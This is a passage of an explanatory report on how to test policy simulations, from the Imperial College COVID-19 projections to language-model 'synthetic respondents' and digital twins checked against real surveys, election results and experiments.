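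The questions officials asked had shaped the results up to that point. Imperial's paper for SAGE on 25 February already included measures strong enough to suppress the epidemic. According to Ferguson's statement, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, worried that these measures would only push infections into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busier. For the next two weeks SAGE asked the modellers mainly for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one. A simulation can compare only the options people put into it, so officials should ask which options the modellers left out and who decided that.

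### How the projections compared with events

Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 deaths against events, because it assumed that the government would take no measures and people would not change their behaviour, and both assumptions turned out false. Some of the other assumptions behind it can be checked. *Report 9* assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, and according to Ferguson's statement, later studies estimated the rate for the first wave at about 1%.

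The team did less well on the speed of the epidemic. In a second statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimates that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March and says *Report 9* had explored that range. But *Report 9* assumed that each early case infected between 2.0 and 2.6 other people. Nine days later, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Planning Scenarios* (2020) found that a value of 2.8 best fitted the recent growth in deaths and intensive-care patients.

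Peter Coveney of University College London and colleagues later ran a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, changing its inputs to see how much its results changed. They picked the 19 of its 940 inputs that seemed to matter most, gave each a range of reasonable values and ran the simulation about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The inputs typically varied by about 20% around their averages. Projected deaths varied by about 60% in the stricter scenario and 40% in the looser one, so the simulation magnified the uncertainty in the inputs by a factor of two to three.

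*Report 9* had projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. Actual deaths exceeded the totals in most of the runs. The looser scenario came closer but didn't match the data well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Imperial, since neither scenario was exactly what the government did, and *Report 9* never claimed to predict the death toll of the following months.

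The effectiveness of social distancing and how soon an infected person isolates were among the most influential inputs, according to the University of Amsterdam (2020). Both depend on how people behave, which the team knew least about. Coveney nevertheless said the Imperial team had done "the best job possible under the circumstances".

Changing a model's inputs can't reveal the effect of something the modellers left out. Ferguson's statement says that none of the models used to advise SAGE before the lockdown explicitly included care homes or infections caught in hospital, because the modellers lacked data and time. No setting of the 940 inputs could have shown what would happen if the virus got into care homes.

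The Inquiry later concluded that acting sooner could have saved more than 20,000 lives (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*), a figure that is also disputed. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) traces it to modelling by Ferguson's team and reports complaints that the Inquiry presented it as settled fact. The critics are right that the figure is an estimate of the effect of locking down a week earlier, not an observation. Starting sooner while infections were doubling every four days would very probably have saved many lives, but the exact number depends on the model.

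### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

One of the most disputed predictions of that spring, "behavioural fatigue", didn't come from a simulation. It was the idea that people would tire of restrictions, so if a government imposed them too early, the public might no longer comply when it mattered most.

Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the Inquiry she chairs, uses the advice on fatigue as an example of a lack of accountability. SAGE had a group of behavioural scientists, but the government underused it, and the Cabinet Office and Downing Street also had their own teams. A co-chair of the modellers' committee told the Inquiry that its links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, object that the Inquiry treats fatigue as advice that later proved incorrect without asking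 why people accepted it so readily. Their objection is reasonable, and Hallett's account suggests that part of the answer is that nobody has to defend a claim when several teams give advice and it's unclear who is responsible for it.

The claim was also too vague to test. A testable version might be that 50% of households will comply with quarantine in the second week and fewer than 30% in the eighth. Surveys could have checked that within two months, and the modellers could have put the falling rate into CovidSim to see whether it changed the best time to act. *Report 9* used a constant compliance rate for each measure, so it effectively assumed that people would not tire at all. There was little evidence for that either, but readers could find the assumption in a table and try a different one.

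### Tests an official should ask for

The first test is to fit the simulation on one period and check it on another. Imperial's team fitted the number of early infections to the deaths recorded by 14 March, so only later deaths could serve as an out-of-sample test. The ministry's analysts might fit a protest model to the years 2010 to 2018 and check it against 2019 to 2024. The second period should include at least one sharp rise in fuel prices. Otherwise, a model that predicts only ordinary months well will do well on this test and then fail when the subsidy ends.

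The analysts should also vary the inputs, several at a time, and report the whole range of results. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, from the Dutch research institute that took part in the CovidSim analysis, recommends basing forecasts on many runs with slightly different assumptions and giving a range of probabilities. Besides the size of the range, an official should look at whether the ranking of the options changes. *Report 9* states that the relative effectiveness of different policies hardly depended on how contagious the virus was, but its own results include an important exception. The best package for slowing the epidemic combined isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70. With measures triggered early, adding school closures changed the reduction in peak demand for intensive care as follows:

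| People infected by each early case | Without school closures | With school closures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 67% | 69% |
| 2.2 | 69% | 48% |

Closing schools helps slightly in the first case but does a lot of harm in the second, probably because the stronger package prevents so many infections at first that a larger wave follows when the measures end. An official who saw only the first row would not know that the choice depended on such a small difference.

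A third check is to compare the simulation with something much simpler. If each early case infects 2.4 others in a population that mixes evenly, a standard equation gives the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z:

z = 1 − e^(−2.4z)

The answer is about 88%. Multiplying that by Great Britain's 65 million people and a death rate of 0.9% gives roughly 515,000 deaths, close to CovidSim's 510,000. The match is partly luck, since only 81% of people caught the virus in CovidSim. Still, the most famous number in *Report 9* depended very little on the simulated households and commuters. They were needed to compare measures such as closing schools and quarantining households, so those comparisons are the real test of CovidSim's usefulness. For the ministry, the simple alternative is the base rate. If large protests followed three of the last twelve price rises, a simulation has to predict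 protests more accurately than someone who says "25%" every time.

Finally, a second team should rebuild the model from its written description. Rerunning the same code is a weaker check, though even that can be difficult. Coveney's team reproduced the original *Report 9* results exactly in one cloud-computing environment but failed on an ordinary Linux machine. Rebuilding can reveal more. Epstein wrote that his model naturally represents tipping points, but *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence* reworked it and found that its behaviour changed smoothly as the inputs were adjusted. A public version for the modelling program NetLogo also invites users to change Epstein's assumptions, for example by letting agents affect each other's grievance, and see whether the results differ.

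Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they share assumptions. The London School's model supported Imperial's results in early March, but neither model included care homes. Waiting for a second team can also cause harmful delays. Ferguson told the Inquiry that his group published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February, but the modellers' committee, which wanted comparable estimates from several groups, did not report one until after 1 March. In an emergency, the first result should go to ministers straight away with a statement that nobody has yet checked it.

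### Exploring and predicting

Modellers often object to these tests because their simulations are meant to explore possibilities, not to predict anything. This is a fair answer for Epstein. He wanted to know whether a few simple rules could produce sudden rebellions, and said he did not "purport to reconstruct any particular case in detail", so a failed forecast of a riot in Lagos would not count against his work.

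The reply works less well for *Report 9*. The researchers described their work as exploring scenarios, but they also concluded that the government had only one viable strategy. Anyone who recommends one policy over another because it will save lives is predicting a difference between their outcomes. The prediction may depend on many assumptions, but the government will still act on it. Even a modeller who claims only that something could happen should vary the inputs and let others rebuild the model, in case the result comes from one odd setting or a mistake in the code.

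How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on how much error the decision can tolerate. *Report 9* found that even the best package for slowing the epidemic would leave hospitals needing at least eight times the intensive-care beds they had. If that estimate was four times too high, they would still have needed twice as many. Ferguson says the conclusion that hospitals would be overwhelmed held even at the lowest death rate his team thought likely, about 0.4%. Ministers could reasonably act on a rough model when every plausible version of it led to the same conclusion. The earlier plan to flatten the peak needed a much more accurate model, because officials would have had to start the measures at the right time and make them strong enough, but not too strong. A model with uncertain compliance and an uncertain growth rate could not support such fine adjustments.

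The ministry's protest model is unlikely to have that kind of margin. If lowering an agent's hardship from 0.80 to 0.78 can keep it at home, the share of runs that end in a riot may depend mostly on guesses. The analysts can still use the model to work out how a drivers' strike might spread from one city to another and which early signs to watch for.

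## Testing synthetic respondents against real surveys

Analysts can test a silicon sample within days by putting the same questions to real people, whereas they can't properly test a protest model until there are protests to compare it with. The finance ministry is already paying for a survey about the fuel subsidy, so a test would cost it little more than the price of adding a few questions.

### How to run the test

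The analysts need two sets of answers to the same questions, one from personas and one from real people in the same population. They might proceed like this:

1. They pick about fifteen questions. A few can be ones that pollsters ask every month, such as whether people approve of the president. Most should resemble what the ministry wants to know, such as whether people would accept a cash payment in place of cheap fuel.
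2. They write personas to match the people the survey will cover. If the survey reaches only adults with phones, personas without phones don't belong in the comparison.
3. They run the simulation and save its answers, the full prompt and the exact version of the model. Someone outside the team keeps the file.
4. A survey company interviews real people, and the analysts compare the two sets of answers.
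5. If the analysts then change the prompt to get better results, they test the new prompt on new questions.

The simulation comes first because a language model's training text may already contain the survey's results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a large American survey from 2022. The survey's results came out in March 2023, before the model's training data ended in October 2023. The researchers think it unlikely that the training data included results for each demographic group, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose that data. The ministry's survey avoids this problem because its results haven't been published yet. The simulation's model may still have learned from dozens of earlier polls on the president's approval, so accurate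 predictions on that question are only weak evidence that it can predict answers to a question about cash payments.

The analysts can measure the error on one question by averaging the errors over its answer options. Suppose 30% of real people support ending the subsidy, 55% oppose it and 15% don't know, while the simulation gives 38%, 60% and 2%. The errors are 8, 5 and 13 points, an average of 8.7. The analysts should repeat this for each group that matters, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the national figure.

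They also need to check the spread of the answers. Suppose half of real people strongly support the reform and half strongly oppose it, but every persona is neutral. The averages match, but the ministry would expect a divided public to be indifferent. Gong and colleagues used a measure that detects this difference, the earth mover's distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to make the two sets match. On a five-point scale, every answer in this example would have to move two steps.

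Two surveys of real people would differ by chance, so expecting synthetic respondents to match a real survey perfectly is too strict. To set a more realistic standard, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from a large set of real interviews and measured how far each sample's answers were from those of the full set. A simulation with errors of about that size is as accurate as a real survey of 1,000 people. All three work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in synthetic respondents doing badly.

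Some simulations can be shown to fail without survey data because their results are inconsistent. If a model puts opposition at 50% among men and 60% among women, its figure for men and women together has to fall between the two. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, applied this check to ratings of how much harm various claims could do to particular groups, using 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 combinations produced an overall average between the men's and women's averages on at least 80% of the claims.

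Neumann and colleagues also checked whether simulated men and women differed only where expected. GPT-4 showed no difference on obvious statements such as "A circle is round", but it also showed almost none on claims about abortion, where the researchers expected one. GPT-4.1 showed a difference on abortion, but also a small one on the obvious statements. None of the nine models passed the full assessment. Passing wouldn't have shown that a model's answers were accurate, but a ministry can use a failure to rule out a model before paying for a larger test.

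### The early results

The case for silicon samples began with a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They wrote descriptions of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3 predict how each one voted between 2012 and 2020. The predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of this research. They were poor for independents, who don't identify with either main party.

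Presidential votes are about the easiest thing to predict from a description that includes a person's politics, and GPT-3's training text could have covered at least the earlier elections. James Bisbee and colleagues tested a harder task in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024). They gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real survey participants from 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each persona felt toward social and political groups. The average answers were close to the real averages, but they varied much less than real people's answers. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

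Bisbee and colleagues then used the synthetic answers as a researcher would, to estimate how characteristics such as age or party relate to people's feelings. According to the same overview, 48% of these estimates were wrong, and some pointed in the opposite direction from the real ones. A ministry could estimate average opinion correctly and still conclude that older people are more hostile to a reform when they are less hostile. Shor, Kennedy and Austin observe in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) that later research has still generally cited the study as an example of how well language models reproduce overall opinion.

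### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight's first tests were simple, and critics could have blamed the poor results on personas with too little detail. Morris and colleagues therefore tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, then used statistical models trained on about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. They then had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions.

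The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions:

| Subject of the question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
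| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two questions are close to the sampling error of a real poll of 1,000 people. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in those answers, and pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval. The Venezuela question was about events after the model's training. A question about ending a fuel subsidy next month is more like the budget and Venezuela questions than the presidential approval question, so the ministry should expect errors like those toward the bottom of the table.

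Simulations did worse still on questions outside politics. In an earlier Verasight study, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology, with an average error of 14.5 points. The company's first test included a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The simulation got the more popular answer wrong and produced almost no "don't know" responses. Missing undecided people could badly mislead a government, since they are often the ones it can still persuade to support a new policy.

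The strongest simulation also depended on 15,000 interviews with people, and Morris and colleagues put their cost at $65,000 to $70,000. A ministry with that budget could survey the public about the subsidy directly more than once.

### The Pew test

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit American polling organisation, published a comparison of synthetic surveys built from digital twins with the kind of high-quality polling it conducts. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys produced poor overall estimates and large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

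The second problem is that a simulation can identify the majority view but understate disagreement. Suppose 70% of rural drivers oppose the subsidy reform and the simulation estimates 98%. The ministry would be right that most rural drivers are against it, but would overlook the 30% who aren't, and they may be best placed to explain what would make the reform acceptable to their neighbours.

Pew examined topical questions separately, along with how certain the synthetic respondents sounded and how much factual knowledge they showed. A simulated public that knows more than the real one is especially dangerous for policy work. If many motorists don't know that fuel is subsidised, personas that can all explain the subsidy will understand an announcement about it differently from real people. The choice of AI model mattered too, so a test of one model doesn't validate a simulation that runs on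 another.

Pew, like Verasight, has its polling method at stake in this debate. Its AI guidelines, set out in *How Pew Research Center is* (Deane, 2026), rule out using AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. But academic researchers with no survey business to protect have found similar problems, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the results.

### Fourteen Senate elections

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (November 2026) describes a test on 14 competitive races. The simulation ran before the results existed, which rules out leakage. Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each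 candidate. The team froze its forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error that remains without the lean, in points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

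The margin is the gap between the two parties, so an 8-point error in the margin is about 4 points on each party's share. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. Misses of 2 and 10 points, for example, give 7.2 instead of the simple average of 6. The third row follows from the first two, since √(8.3² − 5.7²) is about 6.0. It shows that the synthetic forecasts would still have been less accurate than the polls with the Republican lean removed from both.

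Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that real pre-election polls also understated the Democrats' advantage, though they generally got the election's direction right. The personas understated it more, perhaps because Verasight had matched them to the 2024 election result, which was better for Republicans. The simulation's errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose past votes are least useful for predicting what they will do next.

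Fourteen races on one night are a small test. Polling errors in different states tend to go in the same direction, so the races amount to fewer than 14 independent trials, and a difference of one winner could easily be luck. The gap in accuracy is also modest. A forecast with an 8-point error in the margin might still be useful to someone who had no polls.

But a country without polls would also lack much of the data that went into this forecast. American elections are close to the best case for the method, as Verasight argues, because party loyalty explains most votes and journalists write about every race for months. A simulation that does slightly worse than polls under those conditions would probably do much worse on a new policy in a country with weak party loyalties.

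### Why more agents do not help

A company selling simulations can truthfully advertise that it interviews 100,000 simulated people when a pollster interviews 1,000. In a real survey, a larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance in who is selected. When half the public holds a view, the typical size of that error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

Here n is the number of people in the sample. With 500 people the typical error is about 2.2 points, and with 5,000 it is about 0.7. Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, and their measured error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

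Most of the error is systematic. If that part is 6.5 points, it combines with the chance error as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Number of agents | Systematic error | Chance error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

Using ten times as many agents reduces the error by 0.3 or 0.4 points, and increasing the number to a million reduces it very little further. Verasight's improvement was even smaller, probably because each of its agents gave probabilities instead of a single answer, which leaves less chance error to average out.

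The ministry should therefore ignore any margin of error calculated from the number of agents. For 5,000 agents, the usual formula gives plus or minus 1.4 points, but the measured error was 6.5 points. A truly random sample of only about 60 real people would have a typical error of that size. Real samples are never perfectly random, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how much information the simulation contains.

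Extra detail about each person doesn't reliably help either. When Verasight added voting records and an opinion on tariffs to its personas and switched to a newer model, predictions improved on some questions and got worse on others. Having the model reason step by step about each persona before answering did help in the later simulation, reducing the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Newer models have not been reliably more accurate. In Verasight's first study, GPT-4o-mini did better than four other OpenAI models, and o3 and GPT-5, which came out later, did worse.

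### Do models exaggerate or shrink group differences?

The tests appear to conflict on whether synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups. Pew found that they did, but in the Senate test they mostly got the direction of the differences right and made them too small. In Verasight's June study, the simulation made Republicans too left-leaning and Democrats too right-leaning. The errors averaged 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, about twice the error for the country as a whole.

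*When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models against an American survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries, and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups. Among real Americans, political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, it explained up to 67%. Simulated differences between groups were two to four times too large, and in half of the American cases, a team using the simulation to find the most favourable group would have picked the wrong one. More capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

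The size of the real difference probably explains part of the conflict. Republicans and Democrats disagree enormously about Trump, so a simulation could understate that gap by a lot. They hardly differ in their confidence in banks, so almost any stereotype will overstate the difference.

The form of the model's answer can also affect the size of the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of city residents and 45% of rural residents oppose the reform, a difference of ten points. If the model picks the most likely answer for every persona, all the city personas will oppose the reform and all the rural ones will support it, which increases the difference to a hundred points. If it gives probabilities closer to even, such as 52% and 48%, the difference shrinks to four points. Verasight collected probabilities in both of its 2026 tests, which may help explain why its differences were too small.

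*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. For example, they erased group differences in whether people said they could get services. Different models also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An analyst therefore can't fix the results by shrinking every group difference by a standard amount.

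Ratto's results are more discouraging than those of D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, whose simulated samples often ranked age and education groups in the same order as real surveys did on broad attitudes to AI at work. Both could be right, since some orderings are better known than others. The ministry would have to test the comparison it plans to use, such as drivers against everyone else.

### The groups that matter most to the ministry

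Defenders of simulation see the ability to study small groups as one of its main attractions. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center suggests that an analyst can use a language model to generate more data about populations too small to measure well, and ask it questions that nobody has posted about. A survey of 1,000 people might include only eight minibus drivers, so a simulation that filled this gap would be very useful.

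Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with a large American survey and found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The models relied heavily on each person's party and used other characteristics much less accurately. This works for typical party members but fails for people whose circumstances give them reason to disagree with their party, such as a supporter of the ruling party who drives for a living. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, errors in its first study averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 points for the smallest.

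Ratto found that accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A fuel price rise hurts poor households most. If the ministry used a simulation to decide how much compensation they need, the simulation's largest errors could easily fall on the people with the least money to absorb them.

Personas may add little to simpler methods of prediction. Ratto's three models predicted each group's answers less accurately than assuming that every group gave the national average. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared language models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the American survey, the best language models only tied with the table, and on the international one all of them were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The table can't replace a survey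 on a new subject, because building it requires real answers to the same question. But the comparison shows that a persona's detailed answer may contain no more information than the persona's age, region and schooling.

### Asking for the whole distribution

If personas perform so poorly, an analyst could instead ask the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. Gong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. They asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question 20 times as a member of each group, and separately asked it once for the percentages.

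The direct method came closer than personas to the real average in 1,222 of 1,680 cases (73%), and closer to the full distribution of answers in 77%. It did especially well at matching how much answers varied. Personas from the same group gave answers that were far too alike, while the direct estimates varied slightly too much, an error about a tenth as large. The direct method was also much cheaper because it needed fewer queries. Its errors followed a more regular pattern, so an analyst can better judge in advance which questions and groups to distrust.

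The test covered one model and one country, and leakage may have affected both methods. Even so, a ministry that wants only a rough estimate of opinion has little reason to pay for thousands of simulated people when it could ask the model directly for percentages. Morris and colleagues found something similar. Moving their agents' answers halfway toward the model's own estimate of the national result helped, most of all on hard questions about recent events. Direct estimates also look less like a survey, so an official is less likely to mistake them for one.

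Another alternative to a short persona is to give the model a real person's earlier answers. Researchers tried this with a 2024 survey from Taiwan, asking three open models to predict people's answers to questions they hadn't been shown. The models were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on answers from the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% on attitudes to political parties to 23% on sovereignty, where a mistake would be most serious for a Taiwanese government. The conventional model's answers also varied too little, as in the study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues.

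Whichever method the analysts choose, they should repeat it with the facts in the prompt reordered. When Shor and colleagues gave models the same facts about each person in the same words but changed their order, some national estimates moved by ten points or more. If opposition to the reform is 48% when the persona's age comes first and 59% when region comes first, the analysts should report both figures.

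### The best evidence in favour

Some of the strongest published results come from digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as specific people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people at length and gave the transcripts to a language model, which reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the share of people's answers that their twins match, divided by the share that people themselves repeat two weeks later. If the twins match 68% and people repeat 80%, the score is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. The result is impressive, but the method still requires talking to the public, because each twin was based on a long interview.

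*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes another favourable result, from a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive of 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. This is good evidence that simulation can help a company sort through ideas for such products. However, the study compared answers to hypothetical questions, not actual purchases. People also have long experience of using such products, but not of living without a fuel subsidy.

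StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* makes the boldest claim about accuracy. It reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins against benchmarks from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in online panels. If that held for new questions, the twins would be more accurate than a cheap survey. But the benchmarks were already public, so leakage could account for some of the accuracy. An average of 3.3 points could also include a few questions with errors of 12 points. In Verasight's tests, the largest errors were on the new and specific questions that governments tend to ask.

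These results come from different questions, populations and measures of error, so an official can't rank the products by their headline numbers. The ministry can compare the products for its own use by sending its forthcoming survey questions to any company that wants the contract and asking for sealed answers before the interviews begin. The companies would need only a few hours to answer, and the ministry would learn how large each company's errors are on fuel, compensation and trust in the government.

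## Testing predictions of how people react to a policy

A company could win that competition by describing present opinion accurately and still be wrong about what would change it. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a monthly cash payment would make people more willing to accept the end of the fuel subsidy:

| | Support without the payment | Support with the payment | Effect of the payment |
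|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Simulation | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The simulation gets the first column exactly right, but that is the only column an ordinary survey of present opinion can check. A minister who trusted the simulation would still drop a payment that wins people over. Checking the treatment effect in the last column requires a separate test in which some people hear about the payment and others don't.

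### Realistic answers with wrong effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to none. Three language models then answered as each of these people. The outcomes, all on a scale from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees people earned through a work task.

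The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as conventional statistical models did, missing by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24. But their errors on the treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the statistical models. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on treatment effects was only 0.10, so accurate individual answers for a country were almost no evidence that the predicted effects there were right.

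Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, as a careful ministry might. That prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people. It reduced the error on individual answers by a point or two, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. One model's error on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of duty, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of the nine. It did not consistently make individual answers more realistic, so a tester who looked only at realism could not have relied on that measure to choose it.

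Part of the problem is that the models link attitudes to actions too tightly. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A simulation with the same fault could predict that most opponents of the fuel reform would drive less or join a march, when most real opponents would do neither. When the researchers rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions changed without any clear pattern.

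Two other experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, gave similar results. But all three were about climate change, and Li and Ji used small models that newer ones now outperform.

### Copies of individual people

The best-known attempt to copy individuals is a 2024 Stanford study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with real people. The agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey but were less accurate at predicting decisions. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* reports that their correlation with the real people was 80% on personality tests but 66% in economic games.

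Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the Stanford team calculated correlations across questions for each person. This can make a twin look better than it is. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that children should go to school, mildly agrees that fuel should be cheap and strongly disagrees that officials should take bribes. If a twin gave these three answers for every person, its answers would correlate highly with each person's, yet it couldn't tell a supporter of the reform from an opponent. To test whether twins can do that, researchers have to compare answers across people, one question at a time.

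Peng and colleagues tested digital twins of real people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and the twin. The correlation between their answers averaged 0.20, so on a typical question the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

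| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 63% | 0.00 |
| The question only | 73% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 75% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, so even random answers score 63%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 75% accuracy for a twin that is no closer to its person than a persona with 14 facts. The detailed answers did help the model rank people, so twins might be somewhat useful for identifying which people are more worried than others. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.23. The study has since appeared in the journal *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

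The researchers identified five distortions, and each could mislead the finance ministry:

- The twins were too alike, as short personas also tend to be. Their answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin's answers were closer to those of a persona with the same demographic facts than to those of the person it copied.
- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, the same pattern that Ratto found in simulated groups.
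- They leaned toward certain opinions. The twins were more trusting than the real people and more willing to pay taxes for better health care, so they might also be too willing to accept a reform that frees money for hospitals.
- They were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to know it when many people did not.

The last distortion has an exception that matters when testing a simulation. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whichever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, probably because of leakage, but none in a newly designed one. A ministry deciding whether to automatically enrol poor households in a compensation scheme could run the classic experiment on its twins, get the right result and still be misled about its own scheme.

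### Predicting the results of experiments

For many decisions, the ministry needs to know only the average effect of a message or payment on drivers. Language models have predicted averages much better than individual responses.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 answered as members of the public who had or had not seen each message, and the predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' average answers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before the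 model's training data ended, so leakage is unlikely to explain the result.

The same study found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, to around twice their real size according to Steve Bickley's commentary for QUT. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages really raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. The ministry could safely choose the third message, but if it needed a gain of 6 points to go ahead, it would wrongly do so based on the predicted 8 points, when the real gain is 4.

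Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once, and found lower correlations. This is discouraging for a ministry comparing eight compensation schemes, because it also has to rank several treatments on one outcome.

Differences between groups are harder to predict than overall effects. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments. The simulation reproduced 76% of the main (overall) effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. To decide who should get a cash payment, the ministry needs to know whether the payment raises support more among drivers than among other people, which is an interaction.

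Field experiments can test predictions against what people do in ordinary life, rather than what they say in survey experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics research, with 78% accuracy. Its predictions were less reliable on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the research was well known, some of the results may also have been in the model's training data.

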